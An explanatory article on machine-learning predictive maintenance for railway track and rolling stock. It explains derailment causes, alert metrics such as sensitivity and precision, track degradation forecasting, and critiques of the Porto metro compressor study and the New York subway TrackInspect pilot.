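# Machine-learning predictive maintenance for railway tracks and rolling stock: how reliable predictions must be before they guide safety-critical repairs

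## How railways find faults and what a prediction adds

Predictive maintenance means repairing a part because data suggest it will fail soon, instead of repairing it at fixed intervals or after it has broken. On a railway, the data come from lasers and cameras under a measuring train, infrared thermometers beside the track, and vibration sensors on trains. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past examples instead of following rules written by an engineer, turns those readings into alerts about particular rails, switches or bearings. The railway then has to decide whether an alert justifies sending someone to look, slowing every train on the line, or taking a wagon out of service. Without an alert, it may be tempted to skip an examination it used to carry out. How reliable the prediction has to be depends on which of these actions the railway takes.

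### The parts that can derail a train

Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB), which investigates accidents, counts a derailment whenever one or more wheels come off the normal running surface of the rail. Most derailments are small. In 2025 the board recorded 62 on main track and 293 elsewhere, typically at less than 10 mph while crews were sorting cars, and none of them killed or seriously injured anyone. But in 15 of the main-track derailments, eleven or more cars left the rails, and ten involved dangerous goods. The pattern is similar in the United States, where the largest freight railroads had 687 derailments in 2025, about 70% of them in yards or on customers' sidings, according to AAR's *What Causes Freight Train Derailments?*, a summary of federal data by the industry's trade association.

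Rails crack under millions of wheel loads, often from the inside, and a crack can grow until the rail snaps. Many breaks cause no derailment, but *Rail break and derailment prediction using Probabilistic Graphical Modelling* (2022) notes that rail breaks are often the primary cause of derailments internationally. *Comparing Unit Trains versus Manifest Trains for the Risk of Rail Transport* (2022) tabulates US main-line derailments from 1996 to 2018. Among unit trains, which carry a single commodity, broken rails or welds caused 440 derailments, 18% of the total. Broken wheels caused 9%, failed bearings 7%, buckled track 6%, wide gauge 3.5% and switch defects 2.6%.

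Gauge is the distance between the two rails, and if it grows too wide a wheel can drop between them. Gauge is part of track geometry, the position of the rails relative to each other and to their intended line, as are level, alignment and twist. Wide gauge looks far more important in Wolf (2024), where it accounts for 37% of derailments from the ten most common track causes between 2000 and 2023, just behind broken rails at 39%. The two sets of figures don't really conflict, because Wolf's shares cover only track causes and include all reportable derailments, even slow ones in yards.

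At a switch, tapered blades move sideways to direct the train onto one track or another, and a wheel can climb or split a blade that is worn, broken or not fully closed. On the train, wheels crack, develop flat spots that hammer the rail, or wear until the flange no longer guides them. A failing bearing heats up and can burn off the end of the axle, sometimes within minutes, as happened before the 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio. Brakes endanger a train if they fail to apply, and also if they stick, because a dragging brake overheats the wheel.

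The ranking of derailment causes changes with speed. In *Analysis of causes of major train derailment*, an older American study, broken rails or welds were the leading cause at every speed, but bearings, wheels and axles became prominent only above 25 mph. *Summary of learning* (2024), from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), lists loading, suspension design, wheel wear and track geometry among the causes of freight derailments, and adds that several faults can act together. Inspecting one part at a time can miss such combinations.

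Many faults in the same equipment only delay trains, because signalling engineers design it so that most failures stop traffic. A track circuit is an electrical circuit through the rails that shows the signalling system whether a section is occupied. If a wire breaks, the section shows as occupied, the signal stays red and trains wait. The dangerous failure is when the circuit shows a section as empty while a train is standing on it. Switches can also fail in both ways. If the point machine, the motor unit that moves the blades, jams halfway, the signals stop trains from approaching. But a blade with a broken tip can derail a train even when the motor works. So a company can show large savings from predicting the faults that cause delays and still have almost no evidence about the ones that cause accidents.

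### The existing checks

The oldest check is visual inspection, in which a trained person examines the track on foot or from a slow vehicle. Inspectors notice things that nobody has built a sensor for, such as a blocked drain or mud working up through the ballast. They cannot see inside a rail, and they are bad at judging movements of a few millimetres that appear only under the weight of a train.

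Measuring trains fill the second gap. A track geometry measurement system (TGMS) uses lasers, cameras and motion sensors on a moving vehicle to measure track geometry. Canadian Pacific Kansas City, for instance, sends a train with an instrumented geometry car around its 20,000-mile network in three countries, according to Progressive Railroading's *CPKC is determined to lead the Class I pack* (2026).

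Railways use ultrasound to find cracks inside steel rails. A probe sends high-frequency sound down into the rail, and an echo that returns before the one from the bottom of the rail indicates a possible crack. The need for such a test became clear in 1911, when a derailment at Manchester, New York, killed 29 people and investigators traced it to an internal crack. Test cars now scan rails at 30 mph or more, and a person with a hand-held probe returns to check the suspect places. This follow-up check is field verification, in which a person goes to the flagged place or part and measures or examines it. Indian Railways regularly tests its rails by ultrasound and also runs track recording cars, according to PIB's *On Safer Tracks* (2026), a background paper from the Indian government's press bureau.

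Railways use trackside detectors to check passing trains for faults. A hot bearing detector uses an infrared sensor to measure the temperature of wheel bearings. Other detectors measure the force of each wheel's impact on the rail, which is higher if the wheel has a flat spot, or record the noise of a damaged bearing. Railways had automatic detectors by the 1940s, long before anyone applied machine learning to the readings.

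Finally, mechanics in the workshop measure the wheel profile, remove the wheels and open the bearing. This inspection takes the vehicle out of service, but it is usually the most reliable way to tell whether the part was faulty, so its findings are the natural ones to compare an alert against.

### When to repair

The railway must still decide when to act on what these checks find. *A Survey of AI-Enabled Predictive Maintenance for Railway Infrastructure* (Bris-Peñalver, Verdecia-Peña and Alonso, 2026) reviewed 63 studies and sorted maintenance by what triggers it. Repair after failure is the easiest to organise but typically the most expensive, because the railway can't choose when a breakdown happens. No railway avoids it entirely, and ADIF, which manages Spain's rail infrastructure and employs the lead author, has a standing procedure for it.

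Fixed-interval maintenance is scheduled by time, mileage or use. For example, ADIF's signalling staff may inspect and clean a track circuit every six or twelve months, depending on the model, regardless of its condition. Some of that work is wasted on healthy parts, and a part that wears faster than expected can still fail between visits.

In condition-based maintenance, railways act once a measurement shows deterioration. The European terminology standard, EN 13306, classes both this and maintenance at fixed intervals as preventive maintenance. Predictive maintenance uses the same measurements and adds a forecast of how the deterioration will develop. The survey also describes a further step, prescriptive maintenance, in which software recommends the repair and when to do it, but the field is only beginning to use it.

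### Measuring and predicting

Measuring condition and predicting it are easy to confuse because vendors sell both as AI. For example, a stretch of track might have a nominal gauge of 1,435 mm and a limit of 1,460 mm. A measuring train passes every three weeks and records 1,448, then 1,451, then 1,454 mm. The last reading is a measurement, and it shows that the track is within the limit today. Extending the growth of 3 mm per run in a straight line gives a prediction that the gauge will reach the limit in six weeks.

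The prediction is also less certain than it looks. If the first and last readings could each be wrong by 1 mm, the gauge may have widened by anywhere from 4 to 8 mm over the six weeks of measuring, and it could reach the limit in anywhere from about four to ten and a half weeks. This range assumes that the gauge keeps widening at the same pace, but heavier traffic or a wet month could change that pace.

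This forecast doesn't need machine learning. A camera system that recognises a missing bolt may depend entirely on machine learning, yet it predicts nothing because the bolt is already missing. It is more useful to ask what would prove a product wrong. Anyone with a track gauge can check the 1,454 mm measurement immediately. Checking the forecast takes six weeks, and if a crew repairs the track before then, nobody will find out whether it was right.

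### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose a system examines 1,000 bearings, of which 20 are faulty. These counts are invented, but the proportions are plausible enough to illustrate the terms.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| No alert | 4 | 946 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of examined parts that have the fault, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity, the share of real faults that the system flags, is 16 in 20, or 80%. Precision, the share of alerts that are real faults, is 16 in 50, or 32%. The 34 alerts on sound bearings are false alarms, and the 4 faulty bearings without an alert are missed faults.

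Precision is low even though the system wrongly flags only 34 of 980 sound bearings, about 3.5%. Sound bearings so outnumber faulty ones that even this small error rate produces more false alerts than correct ones. About two in three alerts are wrong, although people who hear "80% of faults detected" often assume that an alert is 80% likely to be right.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading in this setting. The system in the table has an accuracy of 96.2%, but a system that never raised an alert would score 98%. Bris-Peñalver and colleagues nevertheless describe accuracy as an overall indicator of a model's reliability.

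The threshold is the score or reading above which the system raises an alert. Lowering it would probably catch some of the 4 missed faults but would not reduce the 34 false alarms. Lead time is the time or distance between an alert and the failure it warns of. It also affects the counts, because a fault counts as missed if the system does not flag it in time to act. If 3 of the 16 correct alerts came an hour before the bearing failed, and the next safe stopping place was two hours away, those 3 faults would count as missed and sensitivity would fall to 65%.

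### Systems in use in 2026

Indian Railways is testing a Machine Vision Inspection System (MVIS) that photographs passing freight wagons and raises an alert when it detects a hanging, loose or missing component. In March the railway minister told parliament that six were running as pilots, according to KNN India's *AI, ML Technologies Deployed To Enhance Railway Safety And Asset Monitoring* (2026). The minister also listed 24 wheel-impact detectors, 25 systems that monitor bearings and wheels, and three that use image processing to find defects in rails, sleepers and fastenings. These counts don't show how many defects the systems find or miss. India's Press Information Bureau (PIB) lists the cameras under predictive maintenance and inspection, but they detect faults that already exist. The only item listed there with failure prediction as its stated aim is a pilot on signalling equipment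 at selected stations.

Hitachi's product is closer to prediction. At a Japanese trade show in October, the company demonstrated a vibration sensor that attaches to the bogie, the frame under a carriage that holds the wheels, axles and suspension. Software compares the vibration with the normal pattern to look for changes caused by wear. Ubergizmo's *Hitachi Uses AI to Spot Train Problems Before They Cause Delays* (2026) reports the company's own results from two fleets at Great Western Railway in Britain: 50% less downtime for bogie overhauls, 37% less routine maintenance work and 481 extra days of train availability a year. These savings are large if the results hold up, but the results include neither sensitivity nor precision, so they don't show how many developing faults the sensor missed.

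### Adding a check or replacing one

Accounts of the Indian cameras describe two different uses. Sharma (2026), in a Hindi-language report for the news outlet Nai Dunia, presents the new systems as an extra layer of monitoring on top of regular physical checks. India Seatrade News, covering an agreement to install four more units, reports that they are expected to significantly reduce manual inspection. With less manual inspection, staff would have fewer chances to find faults that the cameras miss.

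In the table, 4 faulty bearings raised no alert. If mechanics still examine all 1,000 bearings as before, those 4 are no more dangerous than they were, provided the mechanics don't become less careful because the system has already checked them. Any fault that the system catches and the mechanics would have missed is a gain, in exchange for 34 unnecessary examinations. If the railway drops the old examination, any of the 4 that a mechanic would have found will stay in service. The system may still find more faults overall than the mechanics did, but someone has to show this separately for each kind of fault, because a system can be excellent at detecting hot bearings yet miss cracked wheels.

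US regulators have already let some railroads cut back visual inspections where automated systems measure the track. A railway can judge a prediction system that adds to its existing checks largely by following up the 50 alerts. Before it replaces a check with the system, it also needs to know whether any of the 950 bearings without alerts are faulty, which it can learn only by sending people to examine them.

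## From sensor readings to a fault prediction

Many wrong predictions start before any machine learning, because a sensor reads low or an accurate reading is matched to the wrong piece of track. Turning readings into an alert takes seven steps: sensing, locating, cleaning, extracting features, learning, scoring and alerting. An early error carries through all the later steps and usually can't be detected from the final score.

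### From the sensor to the alert

The sensors can be cheap. In Queensland, Truong-Ba, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensor Fusion for Track Geometry Monitoring*, fitted small accelerometers, which measure vibration, to the bogie of a track recording car, along with a satellite positioning receiver and a single-board computer. For a year the accelerometers took 2,000 readings a second while the car's own instruments measured the same track accurately. The accelerometer readings followed the same pattern as the car's but tended to be too low, and they captured vertical irregularities better than sideways ones. A railway can correct a steady bias like this only if it has compared the sensor with a better instrument. Data collected at this rate are also hard to transmit. Phusakulkajorn, Núñez and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Railway Infrastructure*, point to limited communication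 bandwidth and suggest processing some of the data on site.

The second step matches each reading to a place on the network. Recording cars usually take a measurement every 25 cm, but, as *Optimisation of railway tamping scheduling* explains, the data from one run can be shifted, stretched or compressed relative to another, which makes it hard to follow a defect over time. If a dip appears 10 metres away in the next run's data, software that compares the runs position by position will report that one defect has disappeared and a new one has formed.

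Satellite positioning helps locate readings along the track, although *Train-borne Localization Exploiting Track-Geometry Constraints* (2019) found that the signal got worse or dropped out mostly where dense forest surrounded the track. Software can also calculate distance from speed, but small speed errors add up over a long run. *Evaluation of onboard sensors for track geometry monitoring* (2023) attributes most of the disagreement between its cheap sensors and the recording car to the resulting misalignment. For underground trains, *A methodology for the measurement of track geometry* (2020) matches the measured curvature to the designed sequence of straights and curves, and corrects the position at each curve. The equivalent problem on rolling stock is matching readings to the right wheelset after a workshop has moved that wheelset to another vehicle.

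Cleaning removes vibration from the sensor readings that the track or the part did not cause. Train speed greatly complicates this, because the same track produces different vibration at different speeds. On track with a bump every 10 metres, a train shakes once every two seconds at 18 km/h and twice a second at 72 km/h. The Queensland team chose a filter that suits speeds above 18 km/h, but could not test how much speed matters because both sets of instruments were on the same car.

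The team also had to remove false spikes. These almost never appeared on both rails at once, so the researchers kept only the lower of the two rails' readings at each place. This removes the spikes but would also shrink a real dip under one rail, a loss they accept because the two rails usually deteriorate together. Engineers often interpret track vibration by eye because automatic cleaning is difficult. Milne, Pen and colleagues (2018), in *Automated processing of railway track deflection signals*, explain that signal processing shifts the apparent rest position of the track and that successive wheels push it down by different amounts.

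Weather and repairs also change the readings. In *Spatiotemporal forecasting of vertical track alignment with exogenous factors*, Kosukegawa, Mori and colleagues (2022) tested how much rainfall data and maintenance records improve forecasts, using ten years of measurements from 15 km of the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka. Their neural network's forecasting error rose by almost a quarter when they withheld the maintenance records, but barely changed when they withheld rainfall. Rain may still damage the track, but the earlier measurements could already reflect its effect.

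Maintenance records are often incomplete or wrong. Bris-Peñalver and colleagues report that railways keep much of their most detailed inspection data on paper forms. In *Bayesian Multivariate Track Geometry Degradation Modelling and its use in Condition-Based Inspection*, Truong-Ba, Rebello and colleagues (2023) compared work orders with measurements on a Queensland commuter line. Some of the work orders were for tamping, in which a machine repacks the stones under the sleepers to level the track. They found a tamping order at a place where the track had not improved, and clear improvement elsewhere with no work order. They instead inferred that tamping had taken place wherever all the measurements dropped at once.

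A feature is a number that summarises many readings. In the same study, each 100-metre stretch of track had about 400 values per measurement, and the researchers kept only the largest deviation. This preserves an isolated dip that an average would hide, but the value kept can also come from a single false spike.

A model learns from past examples and scores new readings, and the system issues an alert when a score crosses a threshold. The Queensland line has four thresholds, for tamping within three months, within a month, within a week or immediately. A model can fail if the railway has changed its sensors, trains or repair methods since collecting the training data.

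### Four kinds of model

Anomaly detection scores how far a reading is from normal. For example, a compressor's pressure pattern might be more unusual than 99.9% of last year's patterns. This method needs no examples of faults, but its score doesn't show which fault is present, or whether there is one at all. Fault classification identifies the kind of fault, such as an oil leak, so it needs labelled examples of each kind.

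Degradation forecasting predicts a future measurement and the date when it will cross a limit. It suits things that wear gradually and that the railway measures repeatedly. Remaining-life estimation directly predicts the number of days or kilometres left. Di Costanzo, Coppola and Marrone (2024), in *An artificial intelligence approach for automated asset management of railway systems*, built such a model from the records of Italian diagnostic trains. They extracted 464 series of measurements, each running up to a repair, from about 290 places where crews had repaired the track. They then trained a neural network to predict how many days remained.

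The model's average error was between 21 and 29 days, depending on how the researchers summarised the track. They wanted 60 to 90 days' warning, so an error of this size is tolerable for planning but too large for deciding to leave track alone until the last week. With fewer than ten train passes, the error was larger and the model tended to predict maintenance too early, which is safer than predicting it too late. Because every series ended in a repair, the test provides little evidence of how often the model would predict a need for work on track that was going to stay sound.

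The 2026 survey by Bris-Peñalver and colleagues found no method that works best everywhere. The choice of method depends mostly on the form of the data. Track has by far the most studies.

| Asset | Typical data | Methods in the survey | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail surface | Photographs | Convolutional neural networks, which pick out patterns in images | Location of visible damage |
| Track geometry | Recording-car measurements, repair history | Neural networks, combinations of several models | Future condition or rate of worsening |
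| Overhead line | Weather and past faults; thermal images | Boosted classifiers; fuzzy rules | Likely faults; abnormal heating |
| Power switchgear | Condition data, simulated deterioration | Recurrent neural networks, which process sequences | Best time for maintenance |
| Train radio | Signals from the radio system | Statistical health indicators with classifiers | Type of deterioration |

The survey also covers switches and track circuits, where models mostly use electrical signals, force or sound, but it excludes rolling stock. The first row describes fault detection rather than prediction.

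### Forecasting when track reaches a limit

Track geometry usually worsens a little with every train, but not smoothly. A simple formula for this is:

*z*(*t*) = *z*₀ + *μt* + *σ*√*t* · *ε*

Here *z*₀ is the deviation at the last measurement, *t* is the time since then, and *μ* is the average worsening per unit of time. The last term adds irregular variation, where *σ* sets its size and *ε* is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The √*t* makes the forecast less certain the further ahead it extends. This model is called a Wiener process with drift. In this model, the track can improve slightly between two measurements, as real track sometimes appears to.

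Suppose the limit for deviations in vertical level is 15 mm, and a recording car measures one stretch of track every three months from 1 December 2025 to 1 December 2026. It finds deviations of 8.0, 9.2, 9.8, 11.4 and 12.0 mm. All these figures, including the limit, are invented. The deviation grew by 4.0 mm in four quarters, so *μ* is 1.0 mm per quarter. The remaining 3.0 mm should take three more quarters, so the deviation should reach the limit around 1 September 2027.

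The four steps were 1.2, 0.6, 1.6 and 0.6 mm, so their standard deviation, *σ*, is about 0.5 mm. According to the formula, 95% of possible deviations after *t* quarters lie within 1.96 × *σ*√*t* of the central forecast. The upper edge of that band reaches 15 mm after 1.7 quarters, in early May 2027, and the lower edge after 5.2 quarters, in mid-March 2028.

This range is still too narrow because it treats the drift of 1.0 mm as exact, although it was estimated from only four steps. Allowing for error in the drift widens the range to between late April 2027 and October 2028, and that still leaves out measurement error. A careful planner would work to April rather than September. The next recording run is in March, before either date, and the forecast will restart from it.

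The same formula works with tonnage in place of time. If 5 million tonnes of traffic pass each quarter, the track worsens by 0.2 mm per million tonnes, and the remaining 3.0 mm will last for 15 million tonnes. If traffic doubles, the central forecast shortens from nine months to four and a half. A forecast based on time alone would not reflect this change until the next measurement.

The 2023 Queensland study tested a version of the formula that handles several measurements at once. Truong-Ba and colleagues divided 18 km of track into 182 stretches, held back the last three inspections, and checked the forecasts against them. The 95% range contained 88.9% of the held-back measurements. Another 5.3% lay above it, about twice the share expected from a correct range. These misses are the dangerous ones, because the track was worse than the forecast allowed. When the researchers modelled each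 measurement separately, the range contained only 63.8%.

They also found that the average rate of worsening was much the same on most stretches, but the irregularity, *σ*, differed. This makes planning harder, because a longer history improves the estimate of the trend but can't remove the randomness.

More elaborate models don't necessarily predict much better on the worst track, where accuracy matters most. Kosukegawa and colleagues compared their neural network with a straight line through the last three measurements, which an inspection train takes about every ten days. The network's typical error over all the data was 0.29 mm, compared with 0.50 mm for the line. Where the vertical alignment had deviated by more than 6 mm, the errors were 2.34 mm for the network and 2.48 mm for the line. The network's error there was about eight times its overall error and barely smaller than the line's,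 and the line's predictions were close to the true value more often. The line did badly where crews repaired the track every month, because it took no account of repairs and lagged one inspection behind.

Measuring more often can also narrow the range. In their 2025 study, Truong-Ba and colleagues used a Kalman filter to combine readings from the accurate recording car and the cheap sensors. The filter forecasts the track's condition with the degradation formula, then moves the forecast towards each new reading, by a larger amount the more reliable the reading is. In simulations, weekly readings cut the width of the six-month range for vertical level by more than half, and the range levelled off instead of continuing to widen. The real-world check covered only five recording runs over 34 weeks, and the study did not show that the gain holds on ordinary trains at varying speeds.

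### A compressor on the Porto metro

*An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) covers every step from sensor readings to fault prediction, using recordings from the unit that supplies compressed air on Metro do Porto trains in Portugal. The recordings contain sixteen signals, sampled once a second between January and June 2022. Eight were continuous measurements, such as pressure, airflow, oil temperature and motor current, and eight were on/off signals, such as a low-pressure switch.

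The software summarised each signal over four sliding windows, from about 2 to 23 minutes long. For each window it calculated the average, the spread, three quartiles and a measure of how fast the signal oscillates. This gave 384 new features on top of the 16 signals. The researchers dropped those that hardly varied, leaving 336.

The researchers used the operator's failure reports to label every reading taken during a failure with the type of failure. They also labelled the two hours before each failure, to test whether the model could give advance warning. They kept only the readings from the day before each failure to the day after, so about 39% of the data carried a failure label, a far higher share than in ordinary service.

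The best model was an adaptive random forest, a collection of 50 decision trees that vote on the answer and replace outdated parts as conditions change. It learned online through test-then-train, in which the model classifies a reading, receives the correct label and updates itself before the next reading. Its accuracy was 99.62%, and its F-measure, which combines precision and sensitivity, averaged 98.90% across the four classes (normal and three kinds of failure). With only averages and spreads as features, the F-measure for one kind of air leak had been 61%, so the richer features clearly helped.

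The system also explains each prediction in a sentence built from a template. The sentence lists the features that the trees used most, identifies the sensors with abnormal patterns and how long those patterns lasted, and ends with a conclusion, such as an air leak in the dryer. This gives a mechanic a place to start the inspection. However, the system counts only the branches where a value was above the tree's cut-off, so it leaves out unusually low pressure, the expected sign of a leak.

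All these scores are based on three failures, each of a different type: an air leak in the dryer that lasted four hours, an air leak in the equipment that uses the air, which lasted half an hour, and an oil leak that lasted almost three days. The oil leak supplied 202,684 of the 233,706 failure readings. One reading a second would have given about 43,000 more for that leak, so roughly 12 hours of readings seem to be missing. At most 9% of the failure readings came from the two hours before a failure, and the rest came from leaks already under way.

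The test-then-train procedure further weakens the result. A model cannot predict an oil leak until it has received that label, so it must have learned the label during the leak itself, from nearly identical readings a few moments earlier. In service, nobody could supply labels during the two hours before a failure, because nobody would yet know it was coming.

The test was so easy that a crude rule would beat the random forest. The researchers used one reading in 50, or about 12,000 in all, and with three failures the correct label changes only six times. A rule that always repeats the previous reading's label would therefore make about six mistakes and score 99.95%. The study shows that the software can process the signals fast enough, at 58 readings a second on one processor core, but gives almost no evidence that the system can predict the next leak.

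### Too few failures to learn from

The most important failures have the fewest examples because railways replace parts early and repair track before it becomes dangerous. The Porto study is an extreme case of this problem. Thousands of readings from one leak are still only one example of a failure, from one train in one season, with one cause.

A system with a true sensitivity of only 37% would still catch three failures out of three in a fair test about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 90%, a system has to catch 29 separate failures without a miss. To show that it is at least 99%, the system has to catch 299.

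The usual remedies for scarce failure data give a model more to learn from, but no more real failures to test it on. This is easy to overlook when a study reports a single score for real and artificial data combined.

One remedy is to generate synthetic fault data. Among the studies that Bris-Peñalver and colleagues reviewed, Mohammadi and He created artificial examples of rail defects from real ones. Such techniques typically place new examples between similar real ones, which helps if the real examples cover the main kinds of defect. Otherwise, they just add more examples of the kinds already recorded. For power switchgear, Wang and colleagues generated examples from a physical model of how the equipment deteriorates. This can produce conditions that nobody has recorded, but only through mechanisms that the engineers understood well enough to include in the model.

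In a laboratory, an engineer can cut a groove in a bearing, run it on a test rig and record the vibration from a real fault whose label is known for certain. But a clean groove in a new bearing under steady load is easier to detect than natural wear on a moving wagon, where rail joints, wheel defects and rain add noise. A model trained on laboratory data may also learn to recognise the rig instead of the fault. Such data seem most useful for checking that a sensor can detect a fault at all before anyone pays for a field trial.

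Pooling data has the best evidence of the four remedies, at least for track. In the 2023 Queensland model, Truong-Ba and colleagues estimated each stretch's behaviour partly from its own data and partly from data on the other 181. This narrowed the plausible range for the average rate of worsening by about 90% compared with fitting each stretch alone. But pooling pulls the estimate for an unusual stretch towards the average, and unusual stretches are often the ones to worry about. Phusakulkajorn and colleagues stress that the ground and the track structure are different at every location. Pooling across fleets has the same weakness. A hundred trains of one type provide far more running hours than one train, but a leak on an old compressor in a hot city may look like normal operation on a new one elsewhere.

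The last remedy is to train only on normal data and treat anything unusual as suspect, so that failures are needed only for testing. A common tool for this is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal readings and reconstructs abnormal ones badly. García-Méndez and colleagues list an earlier autoencoder for Porto's compressors with an F-measure of 33.6%, against 98.9% for their own model. The two figures are not really comparable, because the earlier work came out in 2021, before the 2022 recordings existed, and an autoencoder does not receive failure labels as it runs. But 33.6% is probably a better indication of how hard the task is. Cold weather, a new timetable or a replacement sensor can all look abnormal without being faults. The "normal" data may also contain faults that nobody noticed, which the model will then learn to treat as normal.

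## Checking predictions against inspectors and mechanics

To score a prediction, engineers must establish whether the part was really faulty. They use the term "ground truth" for the finding they treat as correct. On a railway, it usually comes from an inspector, a track measurement, a workshop that dismantles the part, or a failure in service. Any of these can be wrong, so a correct alert may be counted as a false alarm, or a missed fault may not be counted at all.

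### What a prediction is scored against

Inspectors' findings cover the widest range of faults, but inspectors miss some. Suppose a line has 100 real defects and inspectors find 80 of them. A new system finds 90, of which 72 are also on the inspectors' list. The other 18 are real, but they count as false alarms unless someone checks them again.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many defects nobody found. The system caught 72 of the inspectors' 80, or 90%. If it is equally good at finding the defects they missed, the 90 defects it found are 90% of the total, so the total is 100 and two defects escaped both checks. But the estimate is too low if the system and the inspectors tend to miss the same defects. For example, a crack deep inside a rail may be invisible to an inspector and undetectable by microphone, and the estimate would leave out such cracks however many there were.

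Track measurements are more precise, but comparing them near a limit can mislead. If the gauge limit is 1,460 mm, a measuring train might record 1,461 mm and raise an alert, and an inspector with a hand gauge might then find 1,459 mm. The alert would count as a false alarm, even though the two readings are consistent if each instrument can be wrong by 1 mm. The train's weight may also push the rails apart slightly, whereas the inspector measures them with no train there. Recording the difference in millimetres is more informative than recording "confirmed" or "not confirmed".

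In a workshop teardown, mechanics can see damage directly, but the bearing they examine is cold, clean and carrying no load. They also have to decide how small a chip in the metal counts as a fault, and they may have the wrong bearing. *Warm Bearing Trend Analysis* (Pinney, Morgan and Blevins, 2002) reports that most North American detectors at the time could not identify a particular car and located a hot bearing by counting axles. A miscount could therefore send mechanics to a healthy bearing.

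A failure in service is the hardest finding to dispute, but it doesn't always show what went wrong first. For example, overheating can destroy the evidence of a bearing's original defect. The lack of a failure proves little, because a cracked wheel may not have broken yet.

### The TrackInspect trial in New York

From September 2024 to January 2025, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the New York subway, tested a system called TrackInspect with Google Public Sector, Google's division for governments and schools. The trial used six Pixel smartphones on four cars of the A line, which stretches 32 miles from northern Manhattan to southern Queens. WIRED's *The New York City Subway Is Using Google Pixels to Listen for Track Defects* and Anderson's CNN story, *Tired of subway delays?*, both report six phones on four cars, but StateScoop's *AI is telling New York subway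 workers if that suspicious sound is a problem* reports six cars.

The phones recorded vibration and location, and those under the cars also recorded sound through added microphones. Over the trial they gathered 1,200 hours of sound, 335 million sensor readings and a million GPS positions. The MTA chose the A line partly because it runs both above and below ground. It also has stretches of new construction, which gave the team a baseline.

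Robert Sarno, an assistant chief track officer with 14 years at the MTA, did much of the labelling. He listened to clips and marked suspicious sounds as a loose joint, a loose bolt, or a defect in a rail or tie (sleeper). Sarno told Anderson that the system had highlighted places where the noise exceeded a set level. Inspectors then went to the track and took photographs. Google combined Sarno's labels and the recordings with the MTA's database of track defects to train about 200 prediction models, and the inspectors' findings went back into the training. All the faults Sarno describes already existed when the train passed, so the trial tested detection more than prediction.

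In the MTA (2025) announcement, a Google vice-president states that the pilot "identified 92% of the defect locations found by track inspectors". Google Public Sector's project page, *Keeping New York City moving with AI-driven predictive track maintenance*, defines this widely quoted figure in the same way. The figure is therefore a sensitivity, measured against what inspectors found. Neither the MTA nor Google has given a figure for precision, the share of the system's flags that inspectors confirmed.

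The difference is large. Neither organisation has published the number of defects, so suppose there were 50.

| | Inspectors found a defect | Inspectors found none |
|---|---|---|
| System flagged the place | 46 | unknown |
| System did not flag it | 4 | unknown |

The 92% describes only the left-hand column. If the system flagged 60 places, 46 of them correctly, its precision was 77%, but if it flagged 1,000, it was under 5%. A system that flagged 92% of the line at random would also find about 92% of the defects. The MTA and Google have published no false-alarm rate, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the system detects defects well or flags nearly everything. With only 50 defects, 46 of them found, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 98%.

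It is also unclear whether the system flagged the defects before or after inspectors found them. WIRED describes defects "later pinpointed" by inspectors, while Route Fifty's *AI could aid public transit track inspections* describes defects that inspectors had already identified. If the inspectors went first, some of those defects may have been in the database that trained the models. If the system went first, some of the inspectors' findings came from places it had sent them to, so it was almost certain to have "identified" those defects. Inspectors also walk the track twice a week as routine, an MTA spokesperson told Thorpe (2025) in *New York launches AI-driven track maintenance pilot*. Findings from those walks would make a much fairer comparison, but the published accounts don't separate them from findings prompted by the system.

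Sarno's score of about 80% probably measures something different from the models' scores, though WIRED calls it not much worse than theirs. In Anderson's account, Sarno scored a success when an inspector confirmed a defect that Sarno had heard, which makes the 80% closer to precision. Comparing it with a sensitivity of 92% doesn't show whether Sarno or the software was better.

A larger pilot was supposed to follow, in which Google would build a production version for track inspectors to use. In early 2025 the MTA also asked other suppliers, in *Instrumenting Revenue Cars for Automated Right of Way Monitoring* (2025), how they would reduce both missed defects and false alarms and cope with poor GPS underground. Poor GPS also affects how predictions are scored, because a flag 50 metres from a loose joint counts as a hit under one matching rule but as a false alarm and a missed fault under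 another. The request did not commit the MTA to anything, and it described the sensor data as a supplement to existing inspections.

Neither the MTA nor Google appears to have published results from the larger pilot. In May 2026 Google's page still gave only the figures from the first trial. Published results from later tests by other companies are also incomplete. Transit Tech Lab's *Proof-of-Concept Report* (2025) describes seven test runs by Sahay AI, whose train-mounted system raised 38 alerts, but does not state how many of those alerts inspectors confirmed.

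### Bearings in which the workshop finds no fault

Amsted Rail, an American maker of bearings and other wagon parts, studied freight bearings that railroads had removed from service between 2001 and 2007 because a hot bearing detector had flagged them. *An investigation into wayside hot-box detector efficacy and optimization* (Tarawneh, Aranda and colleagues, 2019) reports that nearly 40% were non-verified, meaning that the workshop found no fault. Taken at face value, the detectors' precision was a little over 60%. This figure describes the detectors and alarm rules of two decades ago, but it is still one of the few based on opening the parts for inspection.

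An alarm may have been correct even when mechanics report "no fault found". The detector may have misread a cool bearing, and Tarawneh and colleagues suspect that measurement error explains many of these cases. But the bearing may also have been hot for a reason that was gone by the time mechanics inspected it. Fresh grease can make a bearing run warm for a while. A dragging brake can heat the wheel next to it, and changing the bearing leaves the brake fault unrepaired. The mechanics may also have opened the wrong bearing or overlooked the damage.

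One way to tell these apart is to run the removed bearing again. In a 2008 field test, engineers fitted 16 bearings to two freight cars and ran the cars along 300 miles of track, past 21 detectors. Two of the bearings had earlier been classed as non-verified, three had known defects, and most of the others were healthy, for comparison. Each bearing had its own onboard thermometers, so the engineers could see whether it heated up again and could identify detector errors by comparing the detectors' readings with the thermometers'. Few railways could do this for every removed bearing, but a sample would show roughly how many of the 40% were mistakes.

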